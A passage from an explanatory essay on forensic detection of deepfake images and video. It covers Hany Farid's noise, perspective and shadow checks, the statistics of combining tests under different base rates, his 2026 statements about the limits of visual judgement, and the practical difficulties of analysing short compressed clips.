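He then took the Fourier transform, which describes a pattern as a sum of waves of different widths and directions. A texture that repeats at regular intervals produces bright spots in the transform, even if it is too faint to see in the picture. The transforms of the generated dog and the picture of the prisoners both had a star-like pattern, which was absent from the transform of the real dog.

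This check needs no straight edges or clear shadows, so it suits a dim room. But it relies on fine detail, which a social media site can destroy by recompressing the picture. A future generator might also leave a different pattern or none. Farid called the star a first suggestion that something may be wrong. He told the audience that "you don't stop after one thing" because no forensic technique is perfect.

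Next he extended lines that should have been parallel in the room, and PetaPixel reports that they had no coherent vanishing point. This is a separate reason to doubt the picture, because compression might hide or imitate a noise pattern but wouldn't make the edges of a room point in the wrong directions. The officer can also check the lines, but has to take the star largely on trust.

Finally, Farid checked the shadows, which were also impossible. The shadow test doesn't assume that anything in the room is parallel, so it would still be valid if the walls were at odd angles. But in a real basement, a second lamp outside the frame could explain the shadows. Each check therefore covers a weakness in another. Farid knew from the start that the picture was generated, so the case illustrates his procedure but doesn't measure its accuracy.

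### Why a failed test counts for more than a passed one

A genuine photograph can't break the rules of perspective, provided the analyst has correctly identified the parallel lines and allowed for the lens. A fake can easily obey them, because the generator happened to get that part right, the forger corrected it, or the picture contains too little to test. The effect on the analyst's opinion follows from a standard formula:

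odds of a fake after the test = odds before × (share of fakes with this result) / (share of real photographs with this result)

Suppose a shadow test fails 30% of fakes and 1% of real photographs. These figures are invented because nobody has measured the real rates for current generators. An undecided analyst starts with odds of 1 to 1 that a picture is fake. If the picture fails, the odds become 30 to 1, a probability of 97%. If it passes, they become 0.70/0.99, or 0.71 to 1, a probability of 41%, which leaves the analyst almost as unsure as before.

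The chance that a flagged picture is fake depends on how common fakes are, as well as on how accurate the test is. Suppose that 1% of the pictures on a website are fake, and that a test detects 90% of the fakes and wrongly flags 5% of the real pictures. Among 10,000 pictures, it flags 90 of the 100 fakes and 495 of the 9,900 real ones, so only 90 of the 585 flagged pictures, about 15%, are fake.

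People judging by eye do far worse. At the rates that Tan and colleagues or Schetinger and colleagues measured, only about 2% of the pictures people flagged on such a website would be fake.

Using more tests helps a lot if their errors are independent. The table assumes three tests with the same error rates and counts a picture only if every test used flags it.

| Tests used | Fakes flagged (of 100) | Real photographs flagged (of 9,900) | Flagged pictures that are fake |
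|---|---|---|---|
| One | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| Two | 81 | 25 | 77% |
| Three | 73 | 1 | 98% |

This is the statistical argument for Farid's three steps. Their drawback is that the share of fakes that pass at least one test rises from 10% to 27%.

In practice, forensic tests aren't fully independent. Strong lens distortion bends the edges of a room and can also move its shadow lines, so a genuine photograph that fails one geometric test because of distortion is more likely to fail another. A noise check and a geometric check are a better pair because their errors have different causes.

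A picture that reaches an analyst is also more likely to be fake than one chosen at random, because someone already doubted it. In CBS News' *Detecting deepfakes, in a world where even reality is suspect* (2026), Farid estimates that half of the content widely viewed on the internet is fake. If half of the pictures tested were fake, about 95% of those flagged by the single test above would be fake. A journalist checking one viral picture and a website scanning every upload should therefore interpret the same positive result differently.

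Passing a lighting or geometry check is only weak evidence that a recording is genuine, which is a problem when an analyst has to defend a real one. Huxiu's *全球顶尖深伪专家法里德不再相信自己的眼睛* (2026), an essay on a Chinese news site, notes that lawyers for Tesla and for defendants in the US Capitol riot cases have dismissed inconvenient evidence as possibly AI-made. CBS News opens its interview with a video that Iran released as evidence that an American missile had struck an elementary school. Consistent shadows in such a recording would rule out some fakes but couldn't prove it genuine. To support its authenticity, an analyst would want the original file, a second recording from another position, or some other record of where the footage came from.

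### What Farid said in 2026

The New York Times profiled Farid in June 2026. According to PYMNTS's *Deepfakes Leave Digital Forensics Expert Doubting His Abilities* (2026), he told the newspaper, "I feel like I'm going blind," and had begun to fail his own tests. Huxiu quotes a passage in which the newspaper reports that he had lost trust in his own eyes within the previous six months.

Both accounts mention his research on photographs, video and cloned voices just before they mention his failures. He therefore seems to have meant fakes in general, both images and video, although neither account gives his scores or separates the two. The change is unsurprising given the experiments above, because an expert's visual system has the same limits as anyone else's and the obvious errors that once revealed fakes have become rarer.

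Farid, a cofounder of the detection company GetReal, said that deepfakes have become good enough to evade tools he created, according to the summary of a July radio interview, Here & Now's *He's trained in spotting deepfakes* (2026). The summary doesn't identify the tools or the type of fake. Farid has helped create both physics-based tests and signal-based detectors, so the remark could apply to the geometric tests, to a classifier that no longer recognises the newest generators, or to both. It doesn't show whether tests based on shadows and vanishing points in particular still work.

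PYMNTS reports that he told a class at Berkeley that he remained confident in his forensic abilities but that each investigation takes time. So he can doubt his impression of a picture at first glance and still trust a careful examination based on measurements.

Farid also continues to explain the methods in public. In his series for the Content Authenticity Initiative, a group that promotes digital records of where a picture came from, he teaches the analysis of shadows, reflections and vanishing points, and the limits of these techniques. The TED talk taught two of the same checks. In August 2026 he discussed how to detect deepfakes in NOVA's *Deepfake Detection and the Future of AI with Hany Farid* (2026). The same month, Maiberg, a journalist who has consulted him since 2017, wrote in *The Future of Deepfakes and the Decline of Reality (With Hany Farid)* (2026) that he still calls Farid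 when he needs help with an image.

However, Farid gave the TED talk in April 2025, 14 months before the profile. The talk shows that he considered geometric checks worth teaching then. The later interviews don't establish how often he finds such errors in images from 2026 generators.

### Checking a video in the time available

Speed is the most immediate difficulty. Farid told his class that an average social media post has a half-life of under 90 seconds, and that "within 20 minutes, the whole ballgame's basically over." Huxiu reports that an expert can handle about a dozen cases a day, or roughly 40 minutes each in an eight-hour day. By then, most of the audience has already seen the post. A careful analysis is therefore more useful to a court or a newspaper than to the people who saw the clip first.

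Video also multiplies the work. A five-second clip at 25 frames per second has 125 frames. Marking ten lines in each frame, at ten seconds per line, would take about three and a half hours. In practice, the analyst has to choose a few frames, preferably ones with sharp shadows and the widest range of camera positions. Software can follow a marked corner from frame to frame, but someone still has to check that it hasn't slipped onto a different edge.

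A short clip may not contain enough camera movement to test. If the camera from the earlier examples moves only 5 centimetres sideways before the clip ends, a point 10 metres away shifts by 5 pixels, so a 2-pixel error in matching the point is 40% of the shift. A longer version of the clip would help more than a more sophisticated calculation.

Compression and resizing make an analyst's marks less precise. Shrinking an image to a third of its width preserves the geometry, but each edge then spans a third as many pixels, so a one-pixel error in marking an edge throws the extended line off by three times as much relative to the picture.

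Extra frames recover less of this precision than an analyst might hope. Averaging 25 marks of the same corner would cut the error to a fifth if the errors were independent. But video compression often copies unchanged parts of the picture from one frame to the next, so a corner that is blurred or slightly displaced in one frame can stay that way in later ones.

Many clips also have hardly any straight lines. A clip of someone speaking to a phone in front of a plain wall has no vanishing points, and soft indoor light may leave no usable shadows. The analyst should then report that the geometry is inconclusive, rather than treat the lack of errors as a sign that the clip is real.
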